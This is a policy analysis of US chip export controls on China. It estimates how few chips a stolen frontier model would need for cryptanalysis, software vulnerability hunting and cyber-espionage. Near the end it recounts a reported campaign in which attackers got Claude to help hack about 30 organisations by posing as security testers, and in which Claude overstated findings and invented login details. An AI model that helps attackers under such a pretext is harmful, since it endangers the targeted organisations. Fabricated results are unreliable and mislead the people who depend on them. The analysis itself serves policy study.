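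Casual use needs very few chips by comparison. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people each using about 1,000 tokens a day would need only about 1,000 H100 equivalents in total. At the slower rate it assumes for business customers, they would need about 16,000, still less than 1 percent of China's chips. A country with few chips can therefore give nearly everyone a chatbot, but not a team of agents for every office worker.

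Price cuts and user growth show that the shortage has limits. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) finds that Chinese laboratories cut their prices for software developers by up to 99 percent over six months. They also began charging more at peak hours, which suggests that capacity is tight then. TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which had to cap sign-ups a few months earlier, gained about 2 million registered users between early July and mid-August while adding more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

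### How China gets around the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. It combines one estimate based on indictments and press reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain with another based on the number and size of dealers in China. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000. The rest depends mainly on a guess at how much smuggling the authorities and journalists miss.

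Renting is probably an even larger source, if ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100 equivalents is right. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that in November 2026 Nvidia set a quota of 51 percent for non-Chinese customers at its cloud partners. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. High prices suggest that the controls restrict supply, though some chips still get through.

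In the largest single failure of the export controls that Heim describes, Huawei used a proxy company to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of its AI chips. He estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s. That is more than ChinaTalk's combined total for foreign chips bought legally and smuggled in. Huawei probably can't repeat the purchase, but the chips will remain useful for years, and a thief could run a stolen model on them.

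China's government has also made the shortage worse. According to Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, it was discouraging companies from buying the H20 as early as September 2024. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports and later discouraged purchases of the H200. It seems willing to accept a shortage now in return for a stronger chip industry later. Stealing a much better model might change its position, because each chip would become more valuable. The export rules, rather than Beijing's own restrictions, would then limit how many chips China imports.

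Better software can also partly make up for missing chips. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) show in *Whack-a-Chip* that the Chinese company Tencent trained a leading open-weight model on H20s, which it could buy legally at the time. One of the techniques they discuss, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory and runs faster. A thief could quantize a stolen model, but the developer can do the same with the original. Such methods let both fleets do more work and leave the ratio between them about the same.

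Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling weakens the controls, that progress depends less and less on raw computing power, and that smaller models can spread widely without the best chips. The last point is the most damaging to the deployment-scale argument, because if small models can do most of the valuable work, China needs neither a huge number of chips nor a stolen frontier model to benefit. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Its main example, DeepSeek, shows that a company can build a good model cheaply, though DeepSeek's later rationing suggests that serving such a model is harder.

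Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also argued that China already had enough compute. In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, he suggests that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. He was talking about building frontier models, where using more chips for each job might work. But doing so leaves fewer chips for everyone else, which makes a shortage worse.

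### A thief can't borrow the world's chips

In the week that DeepSeek began rationing its free service, one of its models was the most used on OpenRouter. A company with too few chips can reach so many people partly because it publishes its weights. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen (2026) count at least 16 companies outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. Many of them run it on American chips. Chinese laboratories can also earn money when other companies host their models. Moonshot, for example, requires companies that host K3 and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

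This weakens Heim's claim that a shortage of chips limits China's reach abroad. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a good model can rely on foreign companies to supply the hardware, and American chip exports to other countries make this easier.

A government that has stolen a model and wants to keep the theft secret can't use this method. American cloud companies wouldn't knowingly host a rival's stolen model, and publishing the weights would reveal the theft and give the model to everyone else. Renting servers abroad would also be risky, because the data centre's owner might discover what was running there. The government would therefore have to rely mainly on chips it controlled.

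Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total for China falls from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100 equivalents. The rest of the world then has about ten times as many, or six times if each H20 counts as one H100. The thief also couldn't use all 1.8 million, because they belong to many companies and sharing the weights with each additional company would make a leak more likely.

Chinese companies could reduce this disadvantage by moving ordinary work to rented chips abroad, which would free chips at home for the stolen model. Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas would limit this. The thief could also distil the stolen model into a new one, publish it, and let foreign companies host it. The new model might be weaker, but its origin would be harder to prove.

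### Economic and military effects

The economic evidence fits the deployment-scale argument fairly well. Chinese AI companies have had customers they couldn't serve, and a larger supply of chips would have let them serve more. Epoch finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, but lower prices and weaker demand from businesses may explain much of that gap. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use about 40 percent as much AI through paid programming interfaces as American ones do, and it thinks they have built AI less deeply into their work. More chips wouldn't fix that by themselves. These figures measure sales and use, not how much AI has added to a country's output.

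There is very little public evidence that a military needs to run AI on a huge scale to gain an advantage. Heim's commentary argues in economic terms, and the signs of shortage in China come from commercial services. ChinaTalk allots 45,000 H100 equivalents to a mixed category of surveillance, military and industrial uses. Its author has the least confidence in this figure because there is almost no public information about military use.

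Some military and security work probably needs many chips. ChinaTalk gives the example of following people across China's 600 to 700 million cameras in real time. But when chips are short, a government can supply its armed forces before ordinary customers. If 16 chips can run 100 copies of a stolen model, as in the earlier example of two fleets, then one percent of China's 1.8 million H100 equivalents, or 18,000, could run more than 100,000 copies.

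A chip shortage would therefore limit a military directly only if the military needed a large share of the country's AI chips. A shortage could also limit it indirectly, because a country that gets less economic growth from AI will have less to spend on weapons and research. Heim relies on this indirect effect when he describes AI as strengthening the foundations of national power. The effect could matter a great deal over a decade, but it would make little difference in a war that began a year after the theft.

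## Do the argument's defenders, and the rules, allow for uses that need few chips?

Lennart Heim, whose commentary supplies most of the deployment-scale argument, accepts that some AI applications matter for national security without needing much compute. The argument also allows for such uses, because a country that loses chips will give up its least valuable uses first. American rules allow small uses too. Under a November 2026 rule, a data centre outside China can provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100 chips before the new licence requirement applies.

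Small-fleet uses are those that matter strategically but need only a few servers. The effects of mass uses, such as AI labour across a whole economy, grow with the number of copies of the model running.

### What defenders of the controls have said

Heim acknowledged uses that need few chips most clearly in the late-2024 interview in ChinaTalk. After explaining how a shortage of chips holds back a whole AI industry, he added that many less compute-intensive applications "still factor into national security concerns", and that it depends on what people worry about most. He expected a shortage to matter for very advanced agents or for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), but he thought China might already lead in computer vision. He called the balance between compute and risk an open empirical question.

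Heim's example of a light application was AI agents, but agents now use a lot of compute. His distinction between light and heavy applications still holds, because the compute a use needs depends on the number of jobs as well as the size of each. An agent that does one important job needs little compute in total, even if the job takes a week.

Heim also said in the interview that any given capability becomes easier to reach over time, so a task that once took 500 GPU-hours might now take 100. He did not spell out the implication, but two such improvements would cut the chips needed for a fixed task by a factor of 25, which more than cancels a tenfold disadvantage in chips. Chip controls can therefore delay a use of fixed size, but they are unlikely to rule it out for good. Heim himself concluded that it is hard to build a national security policy around specific capabilities.

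Chris Miller suggested that limits on inference have more to do with productivity than with specific threats, though neither he nor Heim committed himself to that view. If it is right, the deployment rationale was never a plan to stop a particular weapon or operation.

Heim and Miller passed over uses that need few chips in an earlier conversation, published as *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023). Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, asked whether China could smuggle in enough chips. He mentioned using 2,000 GPUs to model a nuclear weapon, but set that case aside and asked about a future in which one training run costs $500 billion. Both men answered the question about huge training runs. Miller said that neither 1,000 nor 10,000 chips make a data centre, and that large data centres are few and visible from space.

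That answer doesn't work for the case Schneider set aside, because 2,000 chips at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, draw 3 megawatts, which a fairly small data centre can supply. But the example is weak evidence about stolen models, because it came from the host and because modelling a nuclear weapon usually means simulating physics, which doesn't require a language model.

Heim also said in that conversation that he likes compute as a point of control because nobody can copy a chip, whereas anyone who breaks into a company can copy its data and algorithms. He thought hackers could usually get into even the best-secured companies. This is a good reason to control chips if theft is likely, but the controls are weakest where a thief needs little hardware.

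Heim said the current controls would become completely ineffective if compute stopped being the main factor in what an AI system can do, though he thought a great deal would have to change first. Uses that need few chips present a narrower version of the same problem, because the number of chips is already not their main constraint.

### Huang's claim about China's military

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, uses a similar premise to argue against the controls. In July 2025 he told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* that he wasn't worried about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), using American chips. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the PLA can't rely on American technology because Washington could cut it off at any time, and that China already has plenty of computing capacity, including many supercomputers built by its own engineers. In May 2026, according to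 Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security needs.

The first reason conflicts with what the PLA has tried to buy. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* describes public tenders from 2019 to 2025 in which the Chinese military sought Nvidia's A100, A800, H100 and H800 chips, before and after Washington restricted them. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cites a Jamestown Foundation report that Chinese military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners have begun using DeepSeek's models. The committee also says these models run on restricted Nvidia chips.

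Defenders mainly reply to Huang by citing documents of this kind. McFaul and Bresnick base their case on PLA procurement records in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Both work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington.

The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants American chips, but much weaker evidence that it would have to go without AI if it couldn't get them. A buyer may prefer Nvidia's chips because they are faster or because the buyer's engineers know the software, and still manage with Huawei's. A hospital or a planning office also needs few chips, so the committee's examples fit Huang's second reason fairly well. China has far more chips than these uses need, and its government can supply the armed forces first.

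Huang is therefore probably right that export controls can't deprive the PLA of AI. That doesn't make the controls pointless, because Heim's case for them is mainly about everything else a country does with its chips. Huang's claim is also hard to reconcile with his other main argument, that selling chips to China would make its companies dependent on American technology (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). If the PLA avoids American chips because Washington could cut off supply, Chinese companies have the same reason to be careful, and Beijing has already discouraged them from buying the H200.

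Huang has since become less definite. House lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) notes that he did not repeat his earlier assurance that China wasn't using American chips to train its weapons. He mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall.

Many politicians hold the controls to a stricter standard than Heim does. In the Senate hearing two days later, Senator Tim Scott said that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had never met an American who would let the Chinese military use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Controls that merely make chips scarce can't meet that standard, because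 an army needs only a share of the remaining chips.

### Which uses a country gives up first

Suppose a government could assign every AI chip in its country. It would rank the possible uses by estimated value per chip, then give each use the chips it needs, starting from the top, until it ran out. If the fleet shrank from F chips to F′, the government would lose the uses served by the last F − F′ chips it assigned and keep all those ranked higher.

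A use that needs c chips survives the cut if

A + c ≤ F′

where A is the number of chips that more valuable uses take. A use at the top of the list has A = 0. If it needs 100 chips, it survives a cut from 1,000,000 chips to 100,000, and would survive a further cut to 1,000.

The numbers in the next table are invented, but they show how the same cut can affect some uses much more than others. Value is in arbitrary units.

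| Use | Chips needed | Value | Value per chip | Chips after a cut to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialised state project | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Military planning and intelligence | 5,000 | 500 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Research in priority industries | 60,000 | 3,000 | 0.05 | 60,000 |
| Business services | 400,000 | 8,000 | 0.02 | 34,900 |
| Consumer services | 534,900 | 5,349 | 0.01 | 0 |

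The country loses 90 percent of its chips and about 75 percent of the value it gets from AI. Businesses and consumers bear the whole loss, while the state project and the armed forces carry on as before. A defender of the controls could fairly call this a great success, but a critic worried about the state project could fairly say that the controls did not affect it.

By the same reasoning, the controls would have to block almost every chip to stop the project. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips. If American enforcement had stopped 99.9 percent of them, at least 750 would still have got through, more than seven times the 100 the project needs.

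Small projects could also use chips that China bought before the controls. Heim mentioned in the 2024 interview that DeepSeek had reportedly acquired 20,000 A100s before the US tightened the rules. Those chips are slow by today's standards, and a large public service would soon need more computing power than they provide, but a project that needs 100 chips could use them until they wore out.

### When a small use can lose its place

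In China, as in the United States, companies own most of the chips and care more about revenue than strategic value, so the uses that pay the most get chips first. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found sellers asking up to $3.4 million for an eight-chip server, five to six times the American price. At that price, the 13 servers needed for 100 chips would cost about $44 million. That might deter a university department or a criminal group, but it wouldn't deter a major government, which could also order a company to hand over some of its machines.

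A government may also not know which uses are valuable. Suppose that only one in a thousand promising projects works, that each needs 100 chips for a month, and that nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. Trying all thousand at once would take 100,000 chips. A country with 10,000 chips would need ten months to try them all. Export controls can therefore delay a use that needs few chips while the government is still looking for it, but not after the government has found it.

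The available chips may also be unable to run the model. Just holding a model with 10 trillion one-byte weights in memory takes at least 125 H100s. Controls on chipmaking tools make running it harder, because they reduce the quality of chips as well as the quantity. Heim said that the resulting gap in performance is often four- to sixfold rather than 10 percent. A use that needs 100 of the best chips might therefore need 400 to 600 weaker ones. That is still a tiny part of China's fleet, but it could be a serious obstacle for a country with only a few thousand old chips.

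Small uses can also add up. A thousand agencies with a 100-chip project each would need 100,000 chips, the entire fleet in the example above, and any further project would have to displace another. Under the allocation argument, then, the most valuable small uses would get chips, but others might not.

Finally, many uses don't require a fixed number of chips. A team searching for flaws in software could do something with 100 chips and probably more with 10,000. A government with 100,000 chips can give 10,000 to a top priority, but not to each of 20 priorities. In a shortage, it would run a few projects at full strength and many at a modest level.

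### The threshold in the November 2026 rule

The gap in the controls for rented compute dated from January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

BIS narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of compute to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. The requirement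 also applies if a data centre starts providing that much compute after receiving the chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

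In the earlier example of two fleets, 16 chips ran 100 copies of a model with a trillion weights. At that rate, 760 chips could run about 4,700 copies and write 20 billion tokens a day, enough for 20,000 jobs of a million tokens each or 200 jobs of 100 million tokens each. That would be too little for a national AI service but more than many specialised projects need.

The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of linked data centres that share work. A company that rented from several unconnected data centres might get many more than 760 chips in total. Splitting chips across sites hinders training but not inference, because each site can run its own copies of the model. Morrison Foerster expects companies to comment on how BIS adds sites together, so this part of the rule could still change.

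TPP is also a poor measure of inference. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 80. A customer could rent 760 of either chip without exceeding the threshold, but the H200s would hold larger models and usually generate text faster.

Some routes have no threshold. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A government with stolen weights would be foolish to run them there because the theft might be discovered, and renting from any foreign data centre carries some of the same risk. The threshold matters more to Chinese companies with their own models than to a thief, who would probably rely on chips at home.

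The rules on shipping chips to China are stricter on paper, because an exporter needs a licence for even one advanced chip. But the conditions for getting that licence also mainly limit total volume. A policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026 caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50 percent of the volume shipped to customers in the United States. That cap limits how many chips China gets in total, but it doesn't prevent any one buyer from getting a hundred. Nvidia has since said it is no longer shipping the H200 to China.

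### The low-volume exception of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had already allowed for small amounts. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with several exceptions. One of them, Low Processing Performance, let a buyer receive chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence.

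China could not use the exception. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, it did not cover shipments to Macau or the embargoed countries, or shipments through distributors. The buyer also had to sign a certificate before the chips were shipped. The exception would have helped a university or small company in a country such as India, which otherwise faced the new licence requirement.

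| | 2025 exception | 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Chips shipped to one buyer | Compute provided from one data centre or linked group |
| Amount | 26,900,000 TPP a year | 12,000,000 TPP at any time |
| In H100 chips | About 1,700 a year | About 760 |
| Who could benefit | Buyers outside the embargoed countries and Macau | Companies from the embargoed countries and Macau |
| Status | BIS never enforced the wider rule and has rescinded it | In force since 19 November 2026 |

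The 2025 allowance is weak evidence of how much compute BIS was willing to let China have, even though it looks larger and would have grown every year, since buyers could keep their chips and add more the next year. The 2026 threshold is better evidence because it applies to Chinese companies directly. Even there, BIS was restricting something that had been legal in any amount, so the threshold left 760 chips legal and did not newly permit them.

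### Do the thresholds concede the point?

The language around the thresholds links danger to scale, which is one reason to read them as a concession. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes the 2025 exception as covering amounts of compute that "do not present significant national security risks". In its published answers to questions about the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to reduce the risks from the spread of the most advanced models and the "largest clusters".

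The 2026 rule is harder to read that way. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from having enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The threats it lists include more effective weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption. If any of these takes fewer than 760 chips, the threshold doesn't prevent it.

The threshold also doesn't match what a company needs for training or running a model. Its 760 chips are nearly 50 times the 16 H100s that can run a model with a trillion weights. But they are very few for training, since a job of 5,000 GPU-years would take them more than six years. The threshold therefore seriously hinders training a frontier model or serving a large public, but barely hinders running a few thousand copies of an existing model.

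Ease of administration explains the thresholds at least as well. The new rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. If the threshold were one chip, they would have to do this for every small rental. Data centres can also count the chips a customer rents much more easily than they can find out what the customer does with them. Heim similarly said in 2024 that even someone who knows where the chips are and who is using them can't always monitor the models that run on them.

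BIS is willing to distinguish between uses when it can. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which use a lot of compute, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. A rule aimed at dangerous small uses would have to pick out a few servers doing harmful work among thousands doing ordinary work. Counting chips is easier than determining what they are used for, and it works best for the mass uses that the deployment-scale argument is about.

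So the thresholds show that BIS was unwilling to burden the industry with controlling small uses through chip counts, but probably not that it thinks those uses are harmless. Other export rules restrict military users and weapons work regardless of quantity, and the January 2026 licensing policy keeps them. But those rules depend on the seller knowing who the customer is and what it plans to do, and someone who wants a few servers to run a stolen model has good reason to conceal both.

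The 2025 rule combined its allowance for small amounts of compute with a separate control on the weights of advanced models. When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, it also removed the export classification for weights. American export rules now set a numerical limit on how much remote compute a Chinese company may use, but they have no standing category for model weights, which would make a small amount of compute dangerous.

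## Which uses need only a few copies, and how many chips is that?

With one to five servers, a thief could probably use a stolen model to look for weaknesses in a cryptographic scheme, search an operating system for security flaws, or run a hacking campaign against 30 organisations. Even on pessimistic assumptions, each of these jobs would take well under 1 percent of a fleet of a million chips. But the same kinds of work can use the whole fleet if a country wants to check all its software or read everyone's files. Whether chip controls limit a use therefore depends heavily on how much of it the thief wants to do.

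### From a task to a number of chips

To estimate the chips a task needs, divide the tokens it takes by the time allowed, then by the speed of one server, and multiply by the chips in a server:

chips = tokens ÷ seconds ÷ (tokens per second per server) × chips per server

The number of servers must be rounded up to a whole number before the last step. The servers must also hold the model's weights, which sets a minimum number. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. K3 is too big for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 H100s, so a thief with H100 servers would need at least three to run one copy.

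Speed is the hardest number to estimate. Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens per second its models generate on each chip, so outsiders have to rely on figures from open-weight models. Vaughan (2026) reports in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* that one Nvidia GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, could serve 57.5 AI agents at once, with each agent getting at least 20 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second each, the agents on eight such chips would generate 9,200 tokens a second if none of them paused.

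A thief would probably get less than that. The test used a rack of 72 linked chips, and a single server of similar chips handled only about a third as many agents per megawatt. A model the size of K3 also has nearly twice as many weights to read. Agents also pause, for instance while they wait for a program to run, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* puts the typical wait at about a second after each such step. Allowing for all this, 1,000 tokens a second from eight recent chips is a reasonable working figure, though it is a judgement, not a measurement.

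The true speed could be much lower. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* gives 1,622 tokens a second for each of AMD's MI355X chips, but that counts both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. Agents read far more than they write because they reread their notes and files at every step. In the DeepSeek tests by Quilici and colleagues, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. At that ratio, eight AMD chips running K3 would write only about 60 tokens a second. Nvidia's B300 is faster, at up to 4,051 tokens a second per chip in Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, or about 150 written tokens a second from eight chips.

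Simpler work on a smaller model goes much faster. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports 1.6 to 2.5 million tokens a second from 288 GB300 chips running the older DeepSeek-R1. That is at least 43,000 tokens a second for every eight chips, but it would be a poor guide to the speed of a large model doing long jobs as an agent.

### The attack on HAWK

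Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better way to attack HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which proves that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a competition to become a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years before Claude found the attack.

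The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not that anyone could find one in HAWK. For the smallest version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack did no damage.

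Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours. One rejected the key idea as unworkable, but another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave project management advice. Anthropic puts the cost at about $100,000 at its usual prices.

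Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, a programme that gives defenders early access to the model, lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. If the whole bill was for output, the conversion runs as follows:

1. $100,000 at $125 per million tokens buys 800 million tokens.
2. Spread over 60 hours, or 216,000 seconds, that is about 3,700 tokens a second.
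3. At 1,000 tokens a second per server, the job needs 3.7 servers, so four.
4. Four servers with eight chips each have 32 chips.
5. In a fleet of one million such chips, 32 chips are 0.0032 percent.

Anthropic's reported token count for a similar project supports the first step. Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That project cost about the same and took one billion output tokens, close to the 800 million that the list price implies.

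The speed of the servers matters more to the result than the number of tokens.

| Tokens written per second by eight chips | Servers | Chips | Share of one million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 1 | 8 | 0.0008% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 32 | 0.0032% |
| 60 | 62 | 496 | 0.05% |

Rental prices give an upper limit on how many chips the HAWK project used, without counting tokens. An MI355X rents for $1.50 to $2.10 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. The project cost about $1,670 an hour, which would rent 1,100 of these chips at the lower price. Unless Anthropic sells access for less than the chips cost, the project can't have used many more than 1,100, which is about 0.1 percent of a million.

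It probably used far fewer, because the list price covers much more than chips. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used program for running models, calculates that serving three large open-weight models costs between one-fifteenth and one-hundredth of what Anthropic charges for Opus 5. If the gap was similar for Mythos Preview, the HAWK project would have needed between 10 and 75 chips. Anthropic's model may be more expensive to run, but the estimate of 32 chips is well within that range.

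These recent chips each have roughly two and a half times the raw computing power of an H100. The project needed about 80 H100 equivalents, and the upper limit is about 2,800. About 760 H100s fall below the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and they could run nine such projects at once.

But one successful project is a poor guide to how much computing a government would need. Anthropic reported its best results, and its attempts on several other algorithms produced gains of less than tenfold. If only one project in 100 found something as serious, a government would need 100 projects of this size. It could run them all at once on about 3,000 chips, or one after another on 32 chips in about 250 days.

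A shortage of people to check results may also limit this work before a shortage of chips does. Mythos Preview found its AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that the attack recovered a key within hours on a weakened version of the scheme. The same post calls it worrying that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics, since other schemes may have similar weaknesses that nobody has had time to look for.

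### Finding flaws in software

Anthropic has also published what it cost to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can use. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code, asked it to find a flaw, and let it experiment. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs.

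A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts an ordinary internet connection, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program for handling video, cost about $10,000 and found flaws that years of automated testing had missed.

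At Mythos Preview's list price, $20,000 buys 160 million output tokens. To finish the OpenBSD search in one day, a thief would need to generate about 1,850 tokens a second, which would take two servers with 16 chips in total. Given a week, one server would be more than enough.

A flaw is useful only to an attacker who can write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Starting from flaws that others had published, the model wrote an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, in half a day and for under $1,000. Another exploit, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Each works out to no more than about 185 tokens a second, so one server could work on five such exploits at once.

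These costs show what a thief could do with the model, but not how much of that the thief could already do without it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that earlier models might have found some of the same flaws. The improvement in writing exploits is much clearer. When Carlini and colleagues had the models write exploits for Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

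Searching all important software takes far more computing than searching one program. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects. Searching them all as thoroughly as OpenBSD would cost $20 million. Finishing in a month would take about 500 chips by the same method, or at most 18,500 by the rental limit. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for the defenders in Project Glasswing and other participants. At the launch price, using all those credits in a month would take about 2,500 chips, or at most about 93,000 by the rental limit.

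Checking new code as people write it costs even more. The security company Tenable tested Mythos Preview for more than 500 hours, and Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that continuous scanning would cost about $41,700 a month per full-time employee. That is roughly one chip per employee, so a country would need about a million chips to do this for a million programmers. Tenable considers the cost prohibitive and advises using the model more selectively.

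An attacker who wants to break into one organisation can manage with a couple of servers, because it has to find only one usable flaw. A country trying to protect all its software may need a national fleet of them, so a shortage of chips could leave the thief's own software less well protected.

### Espionage with a few agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got Claude to help by pretending to be security testers. Only a handful of the attacks succeeded.

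The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours looking for a way in and preparing an attack, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the plan. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to steal.

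Anthropic doesn't say how many tokens the campaign used, but says the attackers made several requests a second at its busiest. If they made five a second and Claude wrote 1,000 tokens for each, that would be 5,000 tokens a second, which takes five servers, or 40 chips in total. Counting agents instead gives a lower estimate. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 agent sessions at once on a server with eight B300s, so one such server could have run ten agents for each of the 30 targets, at least with a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

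The campaign is better evidence that such an operation needs few chips than that it works well. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. It also relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, testified about such attacks to a US government commission in April 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) saw a real danger that AI would help China break into more targets, but described the risk at that point as "more hypothetical than realized".

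*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) provides stronger evidence, describing a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government that used no more than eight agents at a time. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that investigated couldn't tell which model the attackers had used. Eight agents would need only a small part of one server, so chip controls could hardly have prevented the attack.

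Even a huge increase in hacking might not use many chips. Taiwan counted 2.63 million attempts a day to break into its government networks in 2025. If an AI agent spent an hour on each attempt, about 110,000 agents would be working at any moment. At 384 agents per server, they would need about 2,300 chips, or 0.2 percent of a million. A larger model would need more, but the country would probably still have chips to spare after attacking every worthwhile target.

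Lohn thinks advantages of this kind are changing China's reasons for stealing American AI. He said China had little motive until recently, but the leading models now give whoever has them a tactical edge, especially in cyber operations. Because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos to the public, China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

### Intelligence analysis and expert advice

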